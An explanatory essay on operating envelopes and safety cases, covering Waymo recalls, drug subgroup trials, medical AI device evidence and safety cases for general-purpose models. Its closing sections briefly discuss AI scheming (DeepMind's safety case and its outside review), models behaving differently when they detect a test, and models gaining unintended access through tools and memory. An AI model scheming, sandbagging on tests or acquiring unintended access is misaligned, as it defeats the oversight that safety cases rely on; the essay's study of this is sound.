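Waymo also recalled software in December 2025 because its cars could drive past a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that, on September 22, 2025, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered software from the August 20 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release.

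In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that repair had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The repair didn't end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty software was in use for only 11 weeks, while the repaired version and its successors had been on the road for about a year. If the fleet met the same number of stopped buses each week, most of the violations would have come after the repair even if it had cut the violation rate by three quarters. To measure the repair's effect, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it.

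Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one for closed lanes, after a collision in which a Waymo was obeying a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked the officer. The company had finished updating the software to address this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Waymo restricted its operating envelope in response to flooded roads before it had a permanent repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping. The car could therefore detect the limit of its safe conditions and still drive past it. Waymo changed the scope of its operations as an interim remedy, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). About two weeks after the recall, it suspended all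 service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Waymo needs only a map, a forecast and someone to make the decision to enforce broad restrictions such as "no freeways" or "no service in Houston today". Narrow rules such as "no flooded lanes" or "no closed lanes" depend on the car recognising the flood or the cones and then responding correctly, which is what these cars had failed to do. The broad restrictions rule out many trips the cars could have made safely, but they are the better choice until Waymo has tested the narrow ones.

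### How far mileage can go

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

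The formula for a test with no failures can be applied to miles driven, but the resulting test rejects many good fleets. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass only about 22% of the time.

Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. If each of the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about 20 months. The mileage problem is now much smaller for an average over all driving.

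Collecting enough miles becomes a problem again when the claim is about one part of the envelope. If only 1% of a fleet's miles are on freeways at night, the fleet needs a hundred times as long to collect 275 million of those miles as to collect 275 million miles overall, and its software will change many times in those years.

Developers can get answers sooner by counting events that happen more often than deaths, such as injuries, airbag deployments or entries into closed lanes. Waymo's crash comparisons use this approach. But the developer then has to argue that the common event predicts the rare one. A car could avoid most small collisions by braking early and still be dangerous in the one situation where it doesn't see a person.

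### Matching the human benchmark

A comparison with human drivers can mislead if the human crash rate comes from a different mix of streets. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi company does three quarters of its driving downtown and has four crashes per million miles. That is a third more than the human average, but people who drove the company's mix of streets would have five, so the company's rate is 20% lower than theirs.

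In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Waymo corrected the human crash benchmark for where Waymo drove. They estimated human crash rates for small areas within each county and weighted them by how much Waymo drove in each. In San Francisco, this raised the benchmark by 10% to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash, because Waymo did more of its driving in places where people crash more often. They also adjusted for the time of day there, which changed the benchmark by −2% to 16%.

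The correction favoured Waymo in most of these cases, but it is correct to make it, and it can also work against a developer. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles in a district, and two of the five happen at a handful of awkward junctions. A robotaxi that never uses those junctions and has three crashes per million miles seems 40% safer than human drivers, but they also have about three per million miles on the roads it uses. A company that removes difficult places from its envelope must therefore remove them from the human benchmark too.

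People have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a company can lower its overall crash rate by adding freeway miles, without its cars driving any better. The human benchmark should therefore include the same share of freeway miles. Matching by place and hour still doesn't account for temporary conditions such as roadworks. To compare the closed-lane incidents with human performance, researchers would need to know how often human drivers who encounter a closed lane enter it.

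### Tesla's junctions and Aurora's nights

Tesla planned to base the operating envelope of its first robotaxi service on what its cars did well. In May 2025, a month before the service opened in Austin, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told CNBC that it would cover only the parts of the city the company considered safest. The cars would take a route around any intersection unless Tesla was highly confident that they would handle it well.

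This is a sensible way to begin, but if Tesla judges each intersection separately by its test drives, the envelope is post hoc and its boundary is very flexible. If a car has a 10% chance of getting into difficulty at an intersection, all five of five test drives through it would still go smoothly about 59% of the time. A rule based on a physical feature, like the delivery robot's kerb limit, would be easier to test. For example, Tesla could exclude every left turn across fast traffic.

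Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, started with broad conditions that its engineers could name in advance. It launched driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing a safety case for that route. At first the trucks drove in daylight and good weather. That summer Aurora announced that they had begun driving at night, and said that it planned to add rain and heavy wind later.

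Aurora's steps are easier to check than Tesla's list of junctions. Anyone can tell whether it is dark, and Aurora gave an engineering reason for the first extension, a long-range laser sensor that detects objects without daylight. A regulator can ask for separate results for each step. The announcements describe conditions Aurora has opened or plans to open, so an outsider would still need the test plan and results to judge whether each step was safe.

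Weather makes the steps hard to separate. A truck on a four-hour journey can leave in sunshine and meet a storm, so a dry-weather envelope requires either a reliable forecast or a safe way to stop, as well as a record of trips the company cancelled or cut short. If Aurora counted only trips completed in good weather, it would leave out the times when its trucks had to detect that the weather had changed.

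### What the rules require when an ODD changes

Developers who follow UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in the US in 2020, must write a safety case that covers the operational design domain (ODD) and keep it valid as the vehicle, its software or its surroundings change. A developer who adds freeways to the ODD therefore has to revise the safety case. The standard sets no pass mark for performance on the road, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

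The UN rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, are also based on a safety case. Many countries apply UN vehicle rules through type approval, in which a public authority approves a design before the maker can sell it. The maker must tell that authority about changes to the approved design, including any expansion of an ODD that is part of the approval. The authority then decides whether the approval still holds or more evidence is needed.

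Under US federal law, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly when a defect appears. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and described the finished remedy to NHTSA on July 2. The recall system therefore gave the public a record of the change but did not require Waymo to prove that the remedy worked before its cars returned to freeways.

California does require permission. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger operating area for Waymo, which had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo's planned service in San Diego also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can also withdraw permission, as it did for freeways a year later.

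The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026, which its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as a comprehensive update. The rules followed three rounds of public comment that began a year earlier, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

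These distances can expose a bad system, but they are too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. A car that crashes ten times per million miles, several times the rate at which US police record crashes, would complete 50,000 miles without a crash about 61% of the time. A truck with the same crash rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 miles without one. Neither total shows how many closed lanes the vehicle encountered.

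## Evidence from medicine

Drug companies were defining post-hoc envelopes long before AI developers were. When a trial has a mixed result, the drug usually looks better in some groups of patients than in others, and the company may ask a regulator to approve it only for a group that did well. In a few cases, researchers then tested the envelope on new data by running a second large trial on similar patients.

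### A sepsis drug for the sickest patients

Drotrecogin alfa, which Eli Lilly sold as Xigris, was a treatment for severe sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The first large trial, PROWESS, tested the drug against a placebo in 1,690 patients. After 28 days, 25% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 31% of those on placebo. Eli Lilly's *Xigris PI*, the prescribing information for US doctors, divides the results by APACHE II score, a measure of how ill a patient is.

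| APACHE II score | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or lower | 82 of 436 (19%) | 83 of 437 (19%) | 0.99 |
| 25 or higher | 128 of 414 (31%) | 176 of 403 (44%) | 0.71 |

In 2001, the FDA approved the sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa only for patients with a high risk of death, such as those with an APACHE II score of 25 or more. Before the trial began, the researchers had planned to compare patients by this score, but also by the number of failing organs and by their level of protein C, a natural anticoagulant. Planning the comparisons limited the possible envelopes, but regulators still chose among them after seeing the results.

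European regulators chose a different boundary from the same trial. In 2002, they authorised the drug for adults with multiple organ failure, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy*. They had a practical reason, since APACHE II scores are hard to determine, as *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) in severe sepsis* explains. But the drug's effect differed less clearly by number of failing organs than by APACHE II score. The relative risk was 0.92 with one failing organ, 0.80 with two, 0.76 with three and 0.78 with four or more.

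The evidence for the American boundary was also fairly weak. If the drug reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion, relative risks as far apart as 0.71 and 0.99 would appear about one time in 20, even before accounting for the other ways of dividing the patients.

*Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes* reports that the FDA made approval conditional on a trial in the lower-risk patients it had excluded. The researchers stopped that trial after enrolling 2,640 patients because they saw no benefit. Of the patients on the drug, 18% died, compared with 17% on the placebo. This supported the decision to exclude lower-risk patients, but it couldn't show that the drug worked in the patients who were getting it. The delivery robot company would have the same problem if it retested only the districts it had dropped.

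In 2007, the European regulator concluded that there was enough doubt to justify a new placebo-controlled trial. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports that trial, which assigned 1,697 patients with septic shock to the drug or a placebo. After 28 days, 26.4% of patients on the drug and 24.2% of those on the placebo had died (relative risk 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28). The drug showed no significant benefit in the subgroups named beforehand, including patients at higher risk of death. Eli Lilly withdrew it worldwide on October 25, 2011 (FDA, 2011).

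The new trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, selected patients who were in shock, so it didn't match either envelope exactly. But 84% of its patients had at least three failing organs, which put them inside the European envelope, and the average APACHE II score was about 25, the American boundary. In the placebo group, 24% died, compared with 44% of the high-risk placebo patients in PROWESS, so the new patients may have been less ill or had better care.

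PROWESS had problems beyond the choice of a subgroup. The interval in the new trial also rules out the 19% reduction in deaths that PROWESS found across all its patients. The PROWESS researchers had stopped early because the drug was doing well, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. They had also changed the eligibility criteria about halfway through, and *Design, conduct, and analysis of a multicenter, pharmacogenomic, biomarker study* reports that this worried the FDA. The drug also raised the risk of serious bleeding, which occurred in 2.4% of PROWESS patients during treatment with the drug, compared with 1.0% on the placebo.

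### Amlodipine and BiDil

Researchers testing amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, in severe heart failure retested a promising subgroup result before anyone relied on it. *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* reports that in their first trial, PRAISE, 33% of patients died on the drug and 38% on the placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.07). The drug made no difference to patients whose heart failure came from blocked arteries. In patients whose heart failure had other causes, it reduced the risk of death by 46% (P < 0.001), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation-1* (2010).

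This was a strong subgroup result by the usual standards. The researchers had planned the comparison and randomised patients separately within each group. A P-value below 0.001 would also have remained significant after a union-bound correction for 50 candidate groups. Still, the researchers concluded only that the possibility needed further study.

The investigators then ran PRAISE-2, with 1,654 patients from the group that had seemed to benefit. In that trial, 278 patients died on amlodipine and 262 on the placebo. The two trials together suggest that the drug has no appreciable effect on survival in severe heart failure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Randomized Amlodipine Survival Evaluation 2* (2013). The original subgroup result would have passed a correction for searching across subgroups, but it was not reproduced in new patients.

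Retests can also succeed, as one did for BiDil, a heart failure treatment that combines two older drugs. The FDA rejected it in 1997 because the early trials did not meet its standards. Researchers then reanalysed those trials and found that the benefit seemed to occur mainly in Black patients. NitroMed, which had acquired the drug, asked for approval on that basis, but the FDA considered the reanalysis only suggestive, according to *FDA approves heart failure drug specifically for black patients*. The agency said one positive heart failure trial could support approval for Black patients, MDedge reported.

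NitroMed ran that trial with 1,050 patients who identified as Black. Those on BiDil had a 43% lower death rate than those on placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early, in 2004, as Drug Topics reported. The FDA approved the drug the following year.

The trial confirmed that BiDil worked in the patients it was meant for, but it included nobody else, so it didn't test the boundary. Critics argued that the data couldn't show a difference between Black and white patients, and that a race-based approval might be a way to avoid a longer and more expensive evaluation. *BiDil for heart failure in black patients* (2007) sets out these objections and the FDA's perspective. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer the narrower claim. Scientific American's *Milestones in the Development of BiDil* reports that the original patent expired in 2007, while the patent for treating African-American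 patients ran until 2020.

A trial inside the envelope is enough for a safety case, because a safety case covers only people inside the envelope. But the trial doesn't justify telling people outside it that the treatment won't work for them.

### How often researchers retest a subgroup

The drotrecogin and amlodipine claims are well known partly because they failed, so they can't show how often such claims hold up. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) examined 64 randomised trials whose abstracts made 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in different groups. A statistically significant difference between the groups supported only 46 of the claims. The trial researchers had planned 13 of those 46 comparisons in advance and had corrected one for multiple testing.

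Later trials or pooled analyses had retested only five of the 46 claims, and none of the five held up. If those five were a random sample of supported claims, the 95% upper bound on the share that would survive a similar retest would be about 45%. But the sample may not be random, because researchers may have retested the claims they found most doubtful, or the most important ones.

These figures don't apply directly to an AI system's operating envelope. A drug trial has to estimate the difference between treated and untreated patients, which takes many more cases than estimating one failure rate to the same precision. With the same number of cases, chance therefore affects an AI developer's results less.

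### Testing a fixed intended use

IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye damage from diabetes, shows how a company can test an intended use it fixed beforehand. The intended use covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of this damage. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The program then determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a doctor checking the photographs first.

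Before the main trial, published in 2018, the company locked the software and set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The researchers recruited 900 people at ten primary-care sites, where staff with no previous experience of this work took the photographs. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The trial therefore tested the software together with the clinics, camera and kind of operator named in the claim.

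The program found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures were above their targets, but the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 92%, so the trial didn't prove that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The FDA authorised the device in April 2018.

These figures leave out the people whose images the program couldn't grade. The reading centre made a diagnosis for 852 participants, and the program gave a result for 819, or 96.1%. If the other 33 all had the disease and went home without further care, the program would have found 173 of 231 cases, or 75%. If those 33 patients all went to a specialist instead, as the device's instructions advise, the screening visit would have led to care for 206 of the 231, or 89%.

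### Quality filters as envelopes

Many programs that grade medical images reject those that are too dark or blurred to read. This is sensible, but it also limits the operating envelope to easier images. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people for eye disease and 100 of them have it. A program can grade everyone or exclude the 200 people with the worst photographs.

| | Without a filter | With a filter |
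|---|---|---|
| People graded | 1,000 | 800 |
| People with the disease among them | 100 | 70 |
| Cases the program finds | 83 | 65 |
| Measured sensitivity | 83% | 93% |
| Share of use inside the envelope | 100% | 80% |

The filter raises the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points, but the program hasn't improved, and 30 people with the disease now get no result. In this example, disease is more common among the people the filter rejects, which is realistic because older patients are more likely to have cataracts that blur the photograph.

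Whether the filter helps patients depends on what happens to the people it rejects. If all 200 see a specialist who finds every case, the clinic identifies 95 of the 100 cases. If only half of the 30 among them who have the disease see the specialist, it identifies 80, fewer than the program would have found without the filter.

Google researchers observed the company's eye-screening program in 11 clinics in Thailand and published their findings in 2020. Nurses often had to take photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and the program rejected about 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months. Patients without a result might have to visit a specialist at another clinic, even when a nurse could see no sign of disease in the photograph. The program had been very accurate in the laboratory, but that accuracy didn't measure how many images it would reject in the clinics.

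Newer devices use a similar filter to decide which cases need a doctor. Oxipit's ChestLink, which received European authorisation in 2022, reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. In a Danish study published in 2023, researchers ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and correctly identified 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal.

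ChestLink would have reported 130 X-rays (8.5% of the total) on its own. Ten of those 130 were abnormal, or about 8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 13%. A safety case for automatic reporting needs this 8% rate as well as the sensitivity, because it is the failure rate inside the envelope. The device still compares favourably with radiologists. Only one of its ten misses was critical, and the radiologists' original reports had recognised only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays.

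The company could let the device report more cases by lowering its confidence threshold, provided it tests a list of thresholds in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test.

### What evidence authorised devices have

IDx-DR had a much stronger test than most medical AI. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218 (24%), and didn't mention one for the other 180.

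The studies were often hard to judge. About half of the 505 records didn't give the study's design. Of the rest, 193 described studies of past cases, 41 described non-randomised studies that followed new patients, and 12 described randomised trials. Only 145 records gave information by sex and 117 by age. These figures cover only what is public, so the FDA may have seen more.

Of the devices, 97% reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This doesn't always require a clinical study. The public record often doesn't show how well a device works for its intended patients, let alone whether the maker chose those patients after seeing the results.

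Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by the time of the survey. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared the recalls with the evidence:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but the missing study may not be the cause. Companies had recalled 12% of devices that combine software with hardware and 2% of software-only devices, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with missing study information had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.84 to 3.52,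 so the link could be strong or absent.

Recalls are also a poor measure of the faults that a post-hoc envelope can hide, because a company recalls a device after somebody notices a problem. If a program misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients, each missed case may look like an ordinary mistake, and nobody will see the pattern without comparing the groups.

Few published studies make that comparison. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 described the patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 (14%) gave both the product's results for such a group and the number of patients in it. Reporting was not clearly better in later studies, and it was not clearly better or worse in manufacturer-funded ones.

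Walston and colleagues calculated how much an average could hide. If a product's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

The formula assumes that every missed case falls in that group. One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% across its studies, and women made up 47% of the patients, so its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. With the same average, sensitivity for a group that makes up 14% of the patients could be zero. Strictly, x should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, since sensitivity concerns only them.

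Such extreme differences are unlikely, but ruling out smaller ones takes many patients. Walston and colleagues estimated, for example, that a study of tuberculosis software would need at least 139 people of each sex who had the disease. If 10% of the patients had tuberculosis, the study would need about 2,800 patients in all. They judged that 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined might be too small for this kind of comparison.

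### What regulators ask for

The FDA and the European Union both begin with a device's intended use. Petrick and colleagues say that makers need enough patients from each relevant subgroup in both the training and test data. When a doctor has to interpret a program's output, the FDA generally also wants a study of doctors using the program, because the program's accuracy alone doesn't show how doctors will respond to its output.

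A device maker can use a Q-submission to ask the FDA about its test data and study plan before it applies for authorisation. If it does so before collecting the data, the agency has an early record of the proposed envelope. This gives some of the protection of preregistration, but only if the maker later compares its final claim with that record.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on software that marks abnormalities in scans is final. The FDA published its broader guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025, so makers should check for a final version before relying on the draft. The FDA's guidance documents don't bind makers, who may propose another approach that meets the law.

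The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to keep monitoring a device after launch and, where appropriate, to collect more clinical data on it (Ardic and Dinc, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, 2026). One aim of that follow-up is to find out whether people systematically use the device outside its stated purpose. The EU's AI Act adds duties on risk management, record keeping and human oversight. It also requires training and test data that sufficiently represent the people a high-risk system is meant for. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

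A medical device's label states its operating envelope but doesn't prevent doctors from using the device outside it. In the US, a doctor may generally use an authorised device for a purpose that isn't on the label, although the maker is not allowed to promote that use. If a hospital uses a program labelled for adults on children's scans, the test results don't cover that use. Software can enforce some limits, for example by refusing scans from an untested machine or from a patient whose recorded age is too low.

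A predetermined change control plan lets a maker introduce certain software changes without a new submission each time, because the FDA has reviewed them in advance. Ardic and Dinc write that such a plan includes limits on what may change, tests for each kind of change, and monitoring of the device in use. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A maker can't use the plan to extend a device beyond its intended use, and the tests still have to guard against gradual decline over many updates.

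### The patients left outside

Narrowing an intended use can be unfair to the patients it excludes. If a program for detecting skin cancer works badly on dark skin, its maker could restrict it to patients with light skin, report excellent results and never collect the images needed to improve it. This would strengthen the program's safety case but leave patients with dark skin unable to benefit from it.

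Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, describe a closely related problem in which an AI system can do well on average while its errors or uncertainty fall mainly on groups poorly represented in the data, and the people in charge don't correct this. They still accept restrictions as a response, and give a hospital four options: go ahead, gather more data, restrict the device's use, or pause or retire it.

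The best argument for restricting a program's use is that a wrong result can be worse than none. Someone told that a cancerous mole is harmless may not ask again for a year. But the choice also depends on what other care the patient can get. Suppose a program finds 75% of cancers in one group and 90% in everyone else. If a specialist who finds 85% is available, the first group is better off seeing the specialist. If there is no specialist and no other screening, excluding that group may leave most of its cancers undiscovered, although a clinic would also have to weigh the harm from false alarms.

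A maker should also distinguish between evidence that a device works badly for a group and a lack of evidence about that group. Confusing the two is especially likely to affect small groups. Suppose a program has a true sensitivity of 87% in every group, and its maker excludes any group in which the program finds fewer than 80% of cases during testing. A group with 200 test cases would almost never be excluded, but one with 15 would be excluded about 12% of the time by chance alone.

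Demanding proof for every group would be even harsher on small groups. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 75%, the program would have to find all 15 cases, and it would miss at least one about 88% of the time. Lee and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference in a small sample as evidence that the device is safe for the group. They suggest using data from other sites, introducing the device in stages, or adding more human review while the hospital collects the missing evidence.

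Excluding patients from a diagnostic program's operating envelope can make it harder to learn whether the envelope can safely be widened to include them, because ordinary use no longer produces results for them. One solution is to run the program on their scans without showing the output to their doctors, then compare it with the diagnoses the doctors eventually make. The patients get their usual care during the test.

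A regulator can also make such research a condition of approval. The FDA did this with drotrecogin, requiring the trial in lower-risk adults. The drug didn't help these patients, so they lost nothing by being excluded, but nobody could have known that from PROWESS alone.

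## Writing and reviewing the safety case

After a clean test, a developer still has to persuade a regulator, a customer or its own managers that the system is safe enough to use. Many safety cases do this with claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot fails on fewer than 2% of runs inside its envelope". Evidence is a record that someone can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A "defeater" is a finding that would undermine a claim.

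The case for a post-hoc envelope needs at least seven claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows how the developer chose the envelope | Results for every condition tested, every boundary considered, and the reason for each limit | A tested condition missing from the record |
| The developer fixed the envelope before the test | A dated plan, held by an outsider, that names the software version | A later change to the boundary, the software or the definition of a failure |
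| The validation data played no part in the choice | An access log, or proof that the data did not exist yet | An engineer who saw results early |
| The failure rate inside the envelope is below the limit | The numbers of failures and runs, the upper confidence bound, and the way the developer drew the cases | A recount that puts the bound above the limit, or test cases unlike those in real use |
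| The system stays inside the envelope | Tests at the boundary and logs from service | Runs outside the envelope that the system did not notice |
| Leaving the envelope is safe | Tests of the stop, retreat or handover | A stop that creates a new danger |
| Someone will reopen the case when it no longer holds | A list of triggers, a person responsible for each, and an expiry date | A trigger that occurred without a reassessment |

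If the record omits a condition the developer tested, the omission weakens the safety case more when the developer relied on a statistical correction for its search over conditions than when it ran a fresh test. Either way, the omission is a reason to distrust the rest of the record.

The claim that the system stays inside its envelope often has the weakest evidence, because tests inside the envelope rarely reach the boundary. Suppose the delivery robot meets 31 unmapped high kerbs during its 2,000 test runs and tries to climb two of them. The 95% upper bound on the share of such kerbs it would try to climb is about 19%, even though its overall failure rate may be well within the limit. Waymo's cars failed at this kind of boundary when they did not recognise closed lanes.

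### An honest and a misleading version

Suppose the robot company's registered test ends with 20 failures in 2,000 runs. The company also has 900 earlier runs on routes that would now be inside the envelope, with four failures. It could write its safety case in either of these ways:

| | Honest version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In ten named districts, on routes with no kerb above 10 cm, the robot with software 4.2 fails on fewer than 2% of runs. | The robot is safe on suitable routes. |
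| Choice of envelope | The company tested 20 districts and dropped ten after seeing the results. It set the kerb limit after finding that the robot tips over above 12 cm. | The company selected the districts best suited to robot delivery. |
| Result | In 2,000 new runs, made after the company fixed the envelope, the robot failed 20 times. The 95% upper bound is 1.5%. | In 2,900 runs on suitable routes, the robot succeeded 99.2% of the time. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2%. |
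| Share of use | The robot accepts 43% of the city's orders. | The robot serves ten districts. |
| Boundary | The robot met 31 unmapped high kerbs and tried to climb two, which count as failures. It backed away safely from the other 29. | The robot detects high kerbs and avoids them. |
| Reopening | Any injury or software update reopens the case, which expires after a year. | The company monitors performance continuously. |

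None of the figures in the misleading version are invented, but its 2,900 runs include the 900 that the company used to choose the envelope, so 1.2% isn't a valid bound. The difference from 1.5% is small because kerbs did cause most of the earlier failures, but a reader of the misleading version can't know that. The word "suitable" also lets the company move the boundary later without changing the claim.

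A regulator that compares headline figures will prefer the misleading version. It can avoid this by requiring every developer to fill in the same rows.

### Envelopes for general-purpose models

The envelope of a general-purpose AI model defines who may use it, for which tasks, with which tools and with what network access. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of claims with such limits. One is that a system is safe when authorised employees use it on text from internal sources. Others are that a system can run only approved tools, or that it can't connect to the internet.

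The surrounding software enforces some limits, such as a network block, and an engineer can inspect these directly. Other limits depend on the model's own behaviour, such as refusing certain requests. The model can refuse some of these requests and fail to refuse others, so the developer has to measure how often it fails and put a bound on the rate.

Tasks are harder to define than roads or patients because they have no scale comparable to a kerb's height or a patient's age. For example, "help with programming" includes both correcting a typo and rewriting the code that controls access to a bank's records.

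Requests to a new model are also harder to sample. The robot company can draw at random from its orders, but a new model has no users yet. Requests to the previous model are a poor guide, because people ask for more when a model can do more, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. A model with ten tools can also use them in 1,023 combinations, and ruling out a 1% failure rate separately for each would take about 306,000 runs without a failure. Three tools have only seven combinations, which would take 2,093 runs. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave differently in each, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

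A developer can make sampling easier by starting with one group of users whose work it can record. Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to process invoices for its finance staff. For a month, the company runs the assistant on a random sample of real invoices while staff do the work as usual, and counts every payment the assistant would have got wrong. The results support a claim about how often the assistant makes payment errors on these invoices, for these staff and with the tools it had. If the company then gives the assistant email access, that creates a new envelope, which this test did not cover.

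### Discovery-driven evaluation

Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. They often found claims that a system was no worse than some baseline, with no evidence of how safe the baseline was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in service and to decisions based on it.

Their "discovery-driven evaluation" pattern is for systems whose abilities and hazards developers discover only through testing. The top claim is that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. The developer supports it as follows:

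1. Show that the controls work, such as limits on access and on the rate of requests.
2. Explain each hazard that testing revealed and how the developer dealt with it. In their example, a model leaks its hidden instructions and the developer adds a filter.
3. Test again after the repair, and show with statistical confidence that the remaining risk is below a threshold.
4. Keep looking for new hazards, and link what turns up to triggers for monitoring.

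This approach suits a post-hoc envelope because it treats a change prompted by testing as a normal part of the argument. Lee and colleagues ask for evidence that is recent, reproducible and complete. But a retest on the same prompts that exposed the leak could meet all three requirements, even though those prompts are selection data. The developer should run the third step on new cases and say so in the safety case.

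Lee and colleagues' worked example, which uses a different pattern, shows how easily a threshold becomes unclear. An AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI. Lee and colleagues sometimes apply their 5% limit to the difference between these two figures, but in the evidence statement they compare it with the 2.8% itself. If the limit applies to the difference, the AI could raise inconsistency from 3% to 8% and still pass.

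### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and said its tests showed that Gemini lacked them.

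In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers describe the results of each spending about a day a week on the case for three months. The operating envelope was "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its memory, tools and monitors.

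The second ambiguity matters because the surrounding software can give the model abilities it lacked in testing. The model can learn about its environment from notes stored in earlier sessions. It can also gain access that nobody meant to give it through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file and then changing a setting.

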